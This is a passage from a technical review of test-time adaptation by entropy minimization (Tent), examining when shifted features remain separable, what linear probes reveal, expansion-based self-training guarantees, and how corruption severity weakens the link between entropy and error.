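Nearly all these results concern self-training with hard pseudo-labels, but research on entropy minimization often starts from a similar premise about small shifts. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) traces the method to the observation that many shifts mainly lower a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. This happens after one short step, when inputs have moved closer to the boundary but few have crossed it.

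That part of the margin argument applies directly to Tent, because it depends only on the shift and the old classifier. The rest of the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the new classifier minimizes the ramp loss on a fixed set of labels, whereas Tent takes one gradient step per batch and its predictions change as it adapts.

Entropy minimization also avoids the problem with soft labels. Soft-label self-training stalls because it holds the old probabilities fixed while it fits new ones, whereas entropy minimization changes both together. Rescaling remains a problem, because a steeper slope lowers the entropy without moving the threshold.

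The outcome in the example of exponential growth also depends on the slope. With a slope of 1, the 49% of inputs at 1 push the threshold left about 80 times as strongly as the misclassified 1% at −0.5 push it right. Entropy minimization would therefore move the threshold into the wide gap and correct every error. With a slope of 10, the inputs at 1 have almost no influence, so the threshold stays between the two clumps of the positive class, and each group that later moves to −0.5 becomes misclassified. Entropy minimization can accumulate errors in the same way if the classifier is already too confident. Maharana and colleagues warn of such gradual accumulation when a model keeps adapting to changing data.

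The Gaussian theorem applies most directly to entropy minimization, because two-class entropy falls steadily as the size of the score grows and so satisfies the theorem's conditions on φ. Entropy minimization can therefore follow the best classifier through a large shift if the data are centered and spread equally in all directions, and if an exact search near the previous solution finds each new one. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether ordinary self-training reaches the solution this search would find, and their theorem doesn't establish that Tent's gradient steps would reach it.

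## Whether shifted features still separate by class when the classifier errs

No adaptation method can restore a distinction between classes that the shift has erased from the data. If the classes are still distinct in the network's features, the errors come from a misplaced boundary, and moving it can correct them. "Distinct" can mean either that the classes are linearly separable, so some linear head would classify them with few errors, or that there is a low-density gap between them. Most of the evidence concerns separability, but according to the cluster view, entropy minimization needs a gap.

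### Separable classes without a gap

Suppose the features are spread evenly along a line from −4 to 4, with one class to the left of 0 and the other to the right. A threshold at 0 makes no errors. After a shift of +1, the features run from −3 to 5 and the classes meet at 1, so the old threshold misclassifies the 12.5% of inputs between 0 and 1. Retraining the classifier head with labels would move the threshold to 1 and eliminate these errors.

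Entropy minimization moves a steep classifier's threshold toward lower density, but here the density is uniform between −3 and 5, so the threshold stays where it is. The ends of the data pull it slightly, but toward the nearer end at −3, away from the correct position.

Common measures of clustering can miss this difference. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance a to the rest of its own class with its average distance b to the nearest other class:

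(b − a)/max(a, b)

It is close to 1 when classes are compact and far apart. The table gives its average for three distributions on a line, each with two equally frequent classes:

| Distribution | Gap between the classes | Lowest possible error | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians centered at −2 and 2 | Yes | 2.3% | 0.69 |
| Evenly spread, divided in the middle | No | 0% | 0.63 |
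| Gaussians centered at −1 and 1 | No | 16% | 0.39 |

The evenly spread classes score almost as high as the classes with a gap. Nearest-neighbor accuracy, the share of points whose closest neighbor belongs to the same class, has the same weakness. With enough data, it would be close to 100% for the evenly spread classes, because only points at the boundary have a closest neighbor from the other class.

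In real networks too, accuracy doesn't always indicate how well features cluster by class. *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) applied k-means to the features of ImageNet classifiers. The clusters matched the true classes much better for a small vision transformer than for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with comparable accuracy on clean images. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared linear probes with nearest-neighbor classification on video features, and the probes had the largest advantage on V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting the features of missing parts of a video. Those features therefore contain class information that a linear head can use even where examples of the same class aren't closest together.

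### Retraining only the head

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, asked whether networks fail under shift because of their features or their heads. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way on several source domains, such as different styles of image, and froze its features. They then trained a new linear head on labeled data from both the source and target domains. They called this "cheating" because a method meant to generalize to a new domain would have no target labels. For comparison, they also trained the whole network on the same data.

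Retraining only the head beat the best methods of the time by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to retraining the whole network, though on a few domains it fell about five points short. The original features therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the target images.

A linear probe can succeed just because it has so many features. With 2,048 features, a linear head can fit almost any set of 2,049 points perfectly, even with random labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the head on images it had not been trained on. They also trained a head on features from a pretrained network that had not yet been trained on the source domains. This second head did not perform well, so the useful features came from training on the source task, and the number of features can't explain the result.

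Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated the damage to the features from the damage due to the head. They froze each network, trained one head on source data and another on a small labeled sample from the target, and compared the two on the remaining target data. Their tasks included Camelyon17, where the model must detect breast cancer in tissue scans from a new hospital, and FMoW, where it must identify land use in satellite images. The table is based on the accuracies and differences they report:

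| Task and type of training | Source accuracy | Target accuracy, source head | Target accuracy, retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, supervised | 90.3% | 79.4% | 86.8% |
| Camelyon17, variational autoencoder | 88.6% | 49.1% | 88.1% |
| FMoW (worst-performing group), supervised | 73.3% | 28.7% | 35.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR (object label), supervised | 99.1% | 50.7% | 51.5% |

For the supervised networks, retraining the head recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy on Camelyon17 but less than a sixth on FMoW. Some of the remaining loss on FMoW may come from too few training examples rather than from the features, because the new head learned from only a tenth of the target data.

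On MNIST-CIFAR, a supervised network never learns the features it will need for the target data. Each image combines a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a plane, so the digit alone is enough to predict the label. In the target data, digits and photographs are paired at random. A head retrained on the supervised network's features to identify the object stays near chance. Self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, average 86.1% on the same task, so the photographs still contain the information that the supervised features lack.

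Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020), in *BREEDS*, found an intermediate case. They trained networks on broad classes such as "dog" and tested them on kinds of dog that were missing from the training data. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people doing a similar task lost little. Retraining the last layer on target data raised accuracy significantly, but not to the original source accuracy or to that of networks trained entirely on the target. The shortfall was smaller for networks trained on adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the model. On one of the four tasks, their accuracy after retraining almost matched their source accuracy.

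*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that a small convolutional network under ordinary training learns both stable features and spurious ones, whose relation to the label can change. The network learns the spurious features faster if they predict the training labels better. A new classification head can then use stable features that the old head neglected, but only if the network learned them well enough. Whether features still separate by class after a shift therefore depends on the source data and the training as well as on the shift.

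### What labels add to a probe

A probe trained with labels can show that a good boundary exists. It can't show that a method without labels would find that boundary.

In Kumar and colleagues' example with swapped labels, a head that uses only the first coordinate is right in every domain. A probe like the one Rosenfeld and colleagues used would therefore reach 100% accuracy on the target, where direct self-training gets every input wrong.

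Shi and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, a network that learns features by compressing images and reconstructing them. On the new hospital's scans, its source-trained head was right 49.1% of the time, about chance for this two-class task, while a retrained head reached 88.1%. The features were still nearly as useful as before for identifying which scans contained cancer.

A probe trained with labels can also learn to ignore differences unrelated to class. *Robust-GCD* (2026) examined unlabeled CIFAR-100 images from classes that were new to the model, after adding Gaussian noise to a quarter of them. In the features of DINO, a self-supervised network, every noisy image had another noisy image as its nearest neighbor, whereas only 25% would by chance. The clearest division in these features may therefore be between noisy and clean images, and entropy minimization, which uses no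 labels, could place a boundary along it. This problem arises when the target data mix clean and corrupted images, and is less of a concern when every image has the same corruption.

### Damage before the last layer

Probes can also be too pessimistic, because the information may be lost inside the network while remaining in the images. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, analyze networks of the form

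f(x) = v·max(Bx, 0)

where B is the first layer, v is the head and the maximum applies to each feature separately. The network fits the source data perfectly. In the target, each input x becomes Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, and the correct output stays the same. They prove two results:

1. *A new first layer is always enough.* Replacing B with BA⁻¹ cancels the change, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx.
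2. *A new head may not be enough.* For some changes A and some data, every possible v leaves errors.

A network with a single feature, max(x, 0), shows why. Suppose the two classes have inputs 1 and 2, and the shift reverses the sign of every input. The inputs −1 and −2 are still different, but both give a feature of 0, so no head can separate them. Changing the first-layer weight from 1 to −1 restores the original features. Someone using a linear probe before that change would conclude that the classes had merged, even though the shift was reversible.

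Lee and colleagues count brightness changes and Gaussian blur as invertible changes of this kind, while pixelation discards information. They also prove a converse for output shifts. If the inputs stay the same and every correct output is multiplied by a constant, a new head is always enough, but a new first layer may not be. For example, if the head has only positive weights, no first layer can make the output negative.

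Their experiments with labeled target data show a similar pattern in large networks. The table gives target accuracy for a vision transformer from CLIP after they retrained different parts of it:

| Part retrained | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |
| First (embedding) layer | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| Last three layers | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 38.9% |

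On Camelyon17, changing the first layer recovered information that a new head could not use. Differences between hospitals include lighting, which alters the image before the network processes it. On FMoW, retraining the last three layers worked best. Retraining only the last layer appeared slightly better than retraining the first, but its accuracy varied by several points between runs, so that advantage isn't reliable.

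The same researchers tested adaptation without labels using MEMO, which lowers the entropy of a prediction averaged over altered copies of one image. They kept the updates from one image to the next. On CIFAR-10-C, updating only the first layer raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.4%, while updating only the last layer left it unchanged. On ImageNet-C, updating the first block of layers raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, updating the last layer left it unchanged, and updating the whole network lowered it to 1.8%.

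These results matter for Tent because it adapts normalization layers throughout the network. It can correct a change before a later layer discards the information, so a probe on the original features may underestimate what Tent could achieve. A better test would recompute the normalization statistics before training the probe, but it would still miss improvements from later updates to the scales and shifts.

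Entropy minimization may not favor a correction even when the network can make it. Suppose the small network above normalizes its input before applying the maximum. The source inputs 1 and 2 become −1 and 1. With statistics recomputed from the target inputs, −1 and −2 become 1 and −1, so the classes separate again but in reverse order. Reversing the sign of the layer's scale γ would correct every prediction. But it would also leave the average entropy unchanged, because it only swaps the two predictions, so minimizing entropy does not favor the correct version over the incorrect one.

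Adapting earlier layers is also risky when there is little supervision. *WISE-ATTA*, which occasionally obtains a label during adaptation, found that using a single label to update only the head was most stable, while updating intermediate or deeper layers often hurt performance. This doesn't conflict with the results of Lee and colleagues, since one label may be too little information to find a repair even when one exists.

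### Direct measurements under corruption and clinical shift

In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) measured clusters more directly. They took the features of 200 CIFAR-10 images from the last encoder layer of a vision transformer and linked any two images whose features were closer than a threshold. As they raised the threshold, small clusters merged into larger ones. Classes with wide gaps between them stay separate over a large range of thresholds.

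On clean images, the classifier was 96.0% accurate and most classes formed separate clusters. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy to 91.5%. The classes merged at smaller distances but mostly remained identifiable, although similar ones such as cats and dogs began to overlap. Changing 10% of the pixels to black or white lowered accuracy to 62.0%, and most classes soon merged into a single cluster. In this experiment, the gaps between classes shrank as accuracy fell, which is evidence against assuming that clusters usually stay intact when a classifier fails.

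The method may exaggerate the merging, because a few stray points can form a chain between two dense clusters. Other measures, such as purity, can err in the opposite direction. Purity is high when each cluster contains mostly one class. In the network's early layers, it was above 0.95 even though the 200 images formed about 199 clusters. Athreya and Rosen therefore also measured whether each class stayed together. On clean images, this score rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to 0.87 in the last.

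Kang and Guo (2026) report in *CAMA* that image features in CLIP models merge under distribution shift. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the features of different images rose from 0.79 for clean images to 0.92 under severe Gaussian noise. A two-dimensional plot of the class scores also shows the class clusters pressed together.

But neither observation shows that the classes had become inseparable. The average cosine can rise because all the features move in the same direction, as the alignment view proposes, without the classes moving closer together. The plot includes only correctly classified images, so it provides little evidence about the ones that need correcting. CAMA combines entropy minimization with a term that keeps the average prediction close to an estimate of the class frequencies. It raised average accuracy on the noise corruptions from 44.7% to 71.3% without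 using labels, so the noisy images must have contained much more class information than the original predictions suggested.

Low accuracy is an equally unreliable sign that class information has disappeared. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Latent Subspace Coefficients Search* (2025) tested its method on images with reduced contrast at severities 1, 3 and 5, and the method helped less as severity increased. At severity 5, accuracy before adaptation was 0.72% in one comparison and 3.84% in another, and adaptation lowered both slightly. The paper concludes that the class signal was "essentially gone", but it inferred this from the model's predictions. On another network, *NEO* corrected many errors under the same corruption just by subtracting the mean feature. To tell missing information from a misplaced boundary, an experiment would have to train a new head on labeled images at each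 severity and probe earlier layers.

In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear heads on the frozen features of 15 networks to classify white blood cells. Macro-F1 (the average of F1 over the classes) was at least 0.98 on images from the source dataset, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.70 on three datasets from other laboratories and scanners. Since every head was trained on source data, these scores measure how well the old boundaries transfer, so they also leave open how separable the new features are.

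The largest measurable change was in the average value of each feature, which suggests a displacement. Sharma and Tapadiva re-estimated the averages and spreads with equal weight for each predicted class, which raised macro-F1 by 0.059 on average. This was 61% of the gain from the same correction with true labels, which was therefore only about 0.10. Most of the lost performance must have another cause. The classes may overlap in the new features, or they may still be separable, but along boundaries that simple recentering and rescaling would not restore. Training heads on labeled cells from each target dataset would help distinguish these possibilities.

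## Whether clusters are enough or the starting classifier must be mostly right

Even if the clusters survive a shift, they may not explain how errors get corrected. Suppose ten equally common classes form ten tight clusters, and every decision boundary runs through a wide gap between them. The predictions then have almost no entropy, and their entropy would be exactly the same if the classifier labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat.

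There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match ten names to ten clusters. All have the same entropy, and only one is right. A random match gets one cluster right on average, so its expected accuracy is 10%. By this argument, clusters can show where the boundaries belong, but the correct names must come from somewhere else.

### Entropy cannot choose the names

With two classes, reversing the sign of the score difference s changes the first class's probability from p to 1 − p. This only swaps the two terms of the entropy, −p log p and −(1 − p) log(1 − p), so H(p) = H(1 − p). Entropy therefore depends on the size of s but not on its sign, which determines the predicted class. With more classes, entropy is a sum over all of them, so rearranging their names doesn't change it.

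*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* draws a stronger conclusion from this symmetry. If two versions of a model both have score differences of at least 10 in size on every target input, both have an average entropy below 0.0005, no matter which inputs they disagree on. They could disagree on half of one cluster, for example. Their error rates are equal whenever each version is right on half of the inputs they disagree on, so the paper isn't quite right to add that the rates must differ unless the true labels of those inputs are all the same. Its main argument doesn't need that claim.

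The stronger conclusion assumes a model flexible enough to assign any subset of points to either class with confidence. With a linear head on fixed features, a boundary that cuts through a dense cluster passes close to some of its points, so the model is uncertain about them. The remaining ambiguity is then mostly about which class label each whole cluster gets.

### Five runs with the same final entropy

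The evidence is the earlier experiment with different random seeds, in which DeYO adapted a vision transformer to zoom-blurred images one at a time. Across five runs, final entropy was between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* concludes that entropy doesn't determine the outcome.

That is true, but the differences between the runs don't look like swapped names. All five runs improved on the unadapted model's accuracy of 27.1%, while randomly matching 1,000 names would have given about 0.1%. The runs also changed the parameters in similar ways. Their final parameters were about 0.92 from the starting parameters but only 0.51 from each other, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.85 between their directions of change.

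This model's results also varied the most across seeds on zoom blur, where the standard deviation was 4.8 points, compared with at most 0.3 on 11 of the other 14 corruptions.

The paper's remedy is to adapt three copies of the normalization parameters and average their predictions. On zoom blur, this raised accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%, and adding a penalty on copies that made similar predictions raised it to 54.8%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, the gains were 1.6 and 2.8 points. Averaging helps when the copies agree on correct answers more often than on any particular mistake, so it would help little if each copy had assigned the clusters to different classes. The results therefore show that runs from the same start can make different errors, but they give no evidence that the runs lose their initial assignment of clusters to classes.

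### How the starting classifier fixes the names

Entropy minimization changes the source-trained model in small steps. In the two-Gaussian example with centers at −2 and 2, swapping the class labels on either side of a threshold at 0 leaves the entropy unchanged, but the model can't swap them gradually without raising the entropy along the way. If the threshold moved across a cluster, the density at the threshold would rise from 0.054 in the gap to 0.20 at the cluster's center, and a steep classifier's entropy would rise 3.7-fold. If the slope instead shrank to zero and reversed, every prediction would pass through 50%, where entropy is highest. Small gradient steps take neither route, so each cluster keeps the label the starting classifier gave it.

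The same stability also preserves wrong cluster labels. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a common assumption in the field that a classifier makes most of its mistakes close to the decision boundary. When a whole cluster has the wrong label, the mistakes extend to its center, where predictions are confident. The sceptic can then ask how accurate the starting classifier must be for its cluster labels to be right.

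### Expansion

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) answers this question for a method that combines pseudo-labels with a penalty for inconsistent predictions. Its main assumption, called expansion, is that each class is well connected. For example, if the class of dog photographs is well connected, the misclassified photographs together with all the dog photographs a small change away from them form a set several times larger than the misclassified photographs alone. Most of the added photographs already had the right label.

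Formally, each input x has a set of allowed changes, made up of all points within a small radius of x or of an altered copy such as a crop. Two inputs are neighbors if their sets overlap. A class expands by a factor c if, for every subset V containing at most a fraction a of the class,

P(neighbors of V) ≥ min(c·P(V), 1)

where P is the share of the class. A second assumption is that few neighbors belong to different classes. The symbol μ stands for an upper limit on how often even the true labels change within an input's set of allowed changes.

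One of their theorems uses no starting classifier. If c is above 1 for subsets of up to half a class, the most consistent classifier that predicts every class often enough has an error of at most max(c/(c − 1), 2)·μ. But this error is measured after choosing the best match between predicted and true names, so the theorem supports the sceptic's point that clusters determine the groups but not their names.

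To recover the names, Wei and colleagues add pseudo-labels from a starting classifier. Let ā be the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The theorem requires ā to be below 1/3 and every subset up to that size to expand by a factor above 3. Let c be the smaller of this factor and 1/ā, since no subset can grow beyond its whole class. The new classifier's error is then at most

2/(c − 1) · (starting error) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

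For example, if 10% of pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, c is 6 and μ is 0.5%, the error falls to at most 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%.

Barely meeting the one-third requirement guarantees little improvement. If 30% of labels are wrong in every class, c can't exceed 3.33, so the bound is at best 25.7%. If 10% are wrong, the bound can be as low as 2.2%.

### How neighbors outvote the mistakes

Suppose a class has 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong pseudo-labels, and c = 6. Suppose also that the new classifier always gives neighbors the same label and disagrees with the pseudo-labels on 100 images, as many as the true labels do.

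1. Suppose the classifier leaves 30 of the mistakes uncorrected. By expansion, these 30 and their neighbors make up at least 180 images.
2. At most 100 of the 180 are among the original mistakes, so at least 80 had correct pseudo-labels.
3. Because neighbors share a label, the classifier must now get those 80 wrong as well.
4. It then disagrees with the pseudo-labels on at least 150 images: the 70 mistakes it corrected and the 80 labels it spoiled. This contradicts the limit of 100.

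By the same count, at most 20 mistakes can remain, because if m mistakes remain, 6m − 100 cannot exceed m. The classifier can also make at most 20 correct labels wrong, so the total error is at most 4%, the first term of the bound. The full proof also allows some inconsistency.

To check whether misclassified images have correctly labeled neighbors, Wei and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates images. For the misclassified images, they searched everything it could generate for similar images with correct labels. They found close neighbors, whereas the nearest ones in a sample of 100,000 generated images were much farther away. This suggests that expansion can hold for the full distribution of images even when a finite sample looks too sparse, although the experiment doesn't measure the expansion factor.

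### What consistency adds to low entropy

The count above depends on neighbors sharing a label, which minimizing entropy alone doesn't require. A flexible classifier could repeat all 100 mistakes with full confidence, but it would violate the consistency requirement.

The two objectives can lead to opposite results even for a single threshold. Suppose the left-hand class has its highest density at 0 and an exponential tail to the left, so that a fraction e^(−t/2) of it lies more than t units from 0. The right-hand class is the mirror image, with its peak at 4 and its tail to the right. Each class forms a single cluster, and no points lie between 0 and 4. A threshold at −0.5 correctly classifies 78% of the left-hand class and all of the right-hand class.

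With a steep slope, entropy minimization moves the threshold left, toward lower density. The threshold never reaches the empty gap, although it starts only half a unit away. Accuracy falls from 89% to 50%.

If we add a consistency requirement with a radius of 1.5, the starting threshold is inconsistent for every input between −2 and 0, a range that contains 63% of the left-hand class. A threshold at 2 is consistent everywhere and disagrees with only 11% of the starting predictions. It minimizes Wei and colleagues' objective and makes no errors.

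Requiring consistency does not remove the need for a gap between the classes. In the earlier example, the classes are spread evenly along a line from −3 to 5 and meet at 1, but the threshold is at 0, so a quarter of the left-hand class is misclassified. For these mistakes to expand by a factor of 3.2, the radius must be 1.1, but then 27.5% of all inputs lie within that radius of the true boundary. The resulting bound on the error is 91%, compared with a starting error of 12.5%.

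Expansion can, however, reveal gaps between classes that measures based on average distances miss. Two round Gaussian clusters in 1,000 dimensions are almost perfectly separable if their centers are eight standard deviations apart. Yet if distances are scaled so that a typical point is one unit from its center, the average distance between two points is 1.414 within a class and 1.437 across classes. The silhouette score would be below 0.02. Wei and colleagues show that such clusters satisfy the expansion requirement if at most 16% of each class has a wrong pseudo-label.

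### Carrying names over from the source

In Cai, Gao and colleagues' *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (2021), the starting classifier may be wrong on every target input. The theory divides the data into groups, such as breeds of dog, each with a source part and a target part that share one true class. In each source part, the starting classifier's share of correct predictions only has to exceed its share for any single wrong class by at least γ.

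The method then looks for a classifier that agrees with the starting classifier as often as possible on source data, subject to a limit μ on inconsistency over both domains. If the source and target parts of a group are connected, a consistent classifier must give nearly the whole group one label. Suppose the starting classifier labels 40% of the source part correctly and assigns at most 20% to any one wrong class. Giving the whole group the correct label matches the starting classifier on 40% of those source inputs, while any other label matches it on at most 20%, so maximizing agreement favors the correct label. The target part gets the same label because it is connected to the source part.

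If each group expands by a factor c above 1, for subsets of up to half the group, the target error is at most

max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ

where r limits how much more common any group can be in the target than in the source. With c = 2, r = 1, γ = 0.2 and μ = 0.1%, the bound is 12%. It approaches zero as μ does, even if the starting classifier stays as poor as before.

This approach solves the example with swapped labels, in which direct self-training misclassified every target input. The positive source point at (1, 1) and the positive target point at (1, −1/3) are 1.33 apart. With a radius between 0.67 and 1, the two are neighbors, while the nearest negative point is 2 or more away. A consistent classifier must therefore give both positive points the same label. With an intermediate domain halfway between them, a radius of 0.33 is enough. Cai and colleagues prove a version of the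 theorem for cases where additional unlabeled data connect the source and target.

They also tested the idea on ENTITY-30, a BREEDS task in which the source and target contain different subclasses of the same broad classes. All models began with features from a self-supervised method that encourages clustering:

| Method | Target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training on the source only | 56.7% |
| Best method that matches source and target features | 64.0% |
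| FixMatch | 72.6% |

FixMatch trains a model to give strongly altered copies of an image the class it predicts for lightly altered ones. It also uses pseudo-labels, and this version corrected the frequencies of the predicted classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. The gains were smaller on datasets where the shift was mainly in style. Adding FixMatch to the feature-matching method raised average accuracy from 89.2% to 89.8% on Office-31 and from 68.0% to 69.6% on Office-Home.

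Tent can't use label propagation as it stands, because it discards the source data and has no consistency term.

### Two round clusters and ordinary gradient steps

The theorems on expansion and label propagation describe the best solution to an objective, without showing that training finds it. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, analyze the training itself. They study two equally common classes centered at m and −m, with the same round, single-peaked spread. The classifier has a weight vector β and no offset. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

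1. It labels a new batch of inputs with the current predictions.
2. It takes a gradient step on a loss that falls as the score |β·x|/‖β‖ grows.
3. It rescales β to length one, so that the loss can't fall just because the weights grow.

If the starting error is at most a constant C, the classifier gets within ε of the lowest possible error. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of unlabeled inputs needed is proportional to d/ε², where d is the number of dimensions.

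The constant turns out to be very small. It is

C = R²/(72·C_ℓ·U′)

where any two-dimensional projection of a cluster has a density of at least 1/U′ within a distance R of the center, and C_ℓ depends on the loss. For Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and the exponential loss (C_ℓ = 1), the most favorable choice of R gives C = 0.16%. The starting classifier must then be at least 99.8% accurate. This is possible only if the centers are at least 5.9 standard deviations apart, so the theorem doesn't even cover the standard two-Gaussian example, where they are four apart.

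The proof requires this much accuracy because it uses a loose bound on the harm from wrong pseudo-labels. With unlimited data, any accuracy above 50% is enough in this symmetric setting. As in Kumar and colleagues' Gaussian theorem, the loss is lowest when β points along m or directly opposite it, and β turns toward whichever direction is nearer. With centers four standard deviations apart, a classifier that is 51% accurate starts 89.3 degrees from m and still turns toward it, while one that is 49% accurate ends with the class names swapped. Frei and colleagues' proof also relies on β starting within 90 degrees of m to rule out swapped names.

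### How much each guarantee requires

| Result | Cluster property | Starting classifier | Algorithm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, clusters only | Expansion above 1; few neighbors across classes | None | Most consistent classifier that predicts every class often enough | Low error after the best renaming |
| Wei and colleagues, with pseudo-labels | Expansion above 3; few neighbors across classes | Less than 1/3 wrong in every target class | Fit to pseudo-labels plus a consistency penalty | Starting error times 2/(c − 1), plus a multiple of μ |
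| Cai and colleagues | Expansion above 1 within groups that join source and target | Right class ahead of every other in each source group; no target requirement | Fit to source predictions with a limit on inconsistency | Error proportional to μ/γ |
| Frei and colleagues | Two round clusters on opposite sides of the origin | At least 99.8% right for Gaussians | Self-training with weights of fixed length | As close as desired to the lowest possible error |

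None of these results covers Tent. The margin theorem for gradual shift doesn't either, and it too requires a good classifier before each step.

The table also shows why overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a starting classifier. With Gaussian clusters at 0.5 and 4.5, 5% of inputs in the left-hand cluster, and the threshold at 0, the classifier is 96.5% accurate overall but classifies only 31% of the smaller class correctly. Entropy minimization moves the threshold left, and the smaller class disappears from the predictions.

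Entropy minimization can fail even when the starting classifier is right on most of each cluster. In the example with exponential tails, the classifier was initially right on at least 78% of each cluster and the gap was empty, yet accuracy fell to 50%. The outcome depended on which side of the density peak the threshold started on.

High accuracy also doesn't ensure that the update relies on the right features. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (2020) describes a model that is correct and extremely confident on most inputs but uncertain on a few. The confident inputs barely affect the gradient. If the uncertain ones contain no useful signal, the model can become more confident about them only by giving more weight to a spurious feature. Entropy minimization then increases that weight, even though the starting entropy was low.

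The starting classifier also doesn't need to be right on most of each cluster. Label propagation can work with no correct target predictions if the method keeps the source data. Even without source data, the correct class may only need more support across the cluster than any other class. Suppose ten cat photographs each give "cat" a probability of 0.30 and give 0.35 to a wrong class that differs for each photograph, with the rest spread evenly over the 998 other classes. Every prediction is wrong, but if an update can raise a class's score for all ten photographs at once, entropy minimization pushes "cat" up by a total of 6.9 and each of the ten wrong classes by only 0.85.

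This may help explain why Tent kept most of its gain in Press and colleagues' experiment without correct predictions, and how models with a starting accuracy below 20% can recover. Neither experiment measured how much support the true class had within each cluster, so the explanation is untested. It is also less convincing for the images whose true class was not among the top ten.

If a wrong label has the most support in a cluster, tighter clusters make the error harder to correct, because the decision boundary would have to cross a higher entropy barrier. Correcting the label then requires other information, such as class frequencies, the position of the source features, or data from an intermediate domain.

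## How corruption severity weakens the link between entropy and error

A mild corruption pushes a few inputs just past the decision boundary, where the model is unsure of them. A severe one can push most of a class well past it, making the model confidently wrong. Low entropy is then a weaker sign that a prediction is right. Yet Wang and colleagues found that entropy and error rise together as corruption gets worse, and used this to motivate Tent. Both can be true because average entropy can rise with severity even as entropy becomes a less reliable guide to which individual predictions are wrong.

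### Three relations between entropy and error

1. *Across datasets.* Datasets with higher average entropy may also have higher error rates.
2. *Ranking within a dataset.* Wrong predictions may have higher entropy than right ones. The AUC, used earlier for crops of an image, measures how reliably they do, with 0.5 meaning chance.
3. *Calibration.* The model's confidence, which is the probability it gives to the predicted class, may match its accuracy. In a calibrated model, predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

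Average entropy can rise with the error rate across corruption severities even if entropy doesn't show which predictions are wrong at any one severity. Suppose every prediction on lightly corrupted images has an entropy of 0.1 and 10% of them are wrong, while every prediction on heavily corrupted images has an entropy of 0.5 and 50% are wrong. Within each set, all predictions have the same entropy, so the AUC for detecting errors is 0.5. If we mix the two sets in equal numbers and rank all predictions by entropy, the AUC rises to 0.74. Results that pool several severities can therefore overstate how well entropy identifies errors among equally corrupted images.

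Improving a model's calibration can also leave its ranking of predictions almost unchanged. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. A common way to calibrate such a model is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by one constant. With two classes, this can't change how predictions rank by entropy, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking only slightly. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made three networks much better calibrated but hardly improved their ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

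Calibration still matters for entropy minimization because an input's gradient shrinks as the model's prediction becomes confident. An overconfident model therefore learns little from many inputs, whether or not its entropy ranks them well by likelihood of error.

### A growing shift in the two-Gaussian example

The two-Gaussian example shows how the three relations change as a shift grows. Let the classifier's slope be 4, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the source data, and keep its threshold at 0 while both classes move to the right:

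| Shift | Error | Average entropy | Average confidence | AUC, all inputs | AUC, left-hand class | Left-hand class's errors within one unit of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 0.060 | 97.7% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 94% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.102 | 95.7% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 86% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 0.146 | 93.6% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 68% |
| 2.5 | 34.6% | 0.132 | 94.2% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 55% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 0.030 | 98.9% | 0.98 | 0.04 | 14% |

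Up to a shift of 2, average entropy and the error rate rise together, as in Wang and colleagues' results. Over the same range, the AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.83, and average confidence goes from matching accuracy to exceeding it by 18.6 percentage points. Both changes happen because errors spread from the threshold into the region where the classifier is confident.

Beyond a shift of 2, even the first relation fails, because average entropy falls while the error keeps rising. The center of the left-hand cluster has crossed the threshold, so fewer inputs lie near the threshold as the shift grows. At a shift of 4, the classifier gets almost half of the inputs wrong, but the average entropy is half its source value, so someone judging by average entropy would conclude that the data had become easier.

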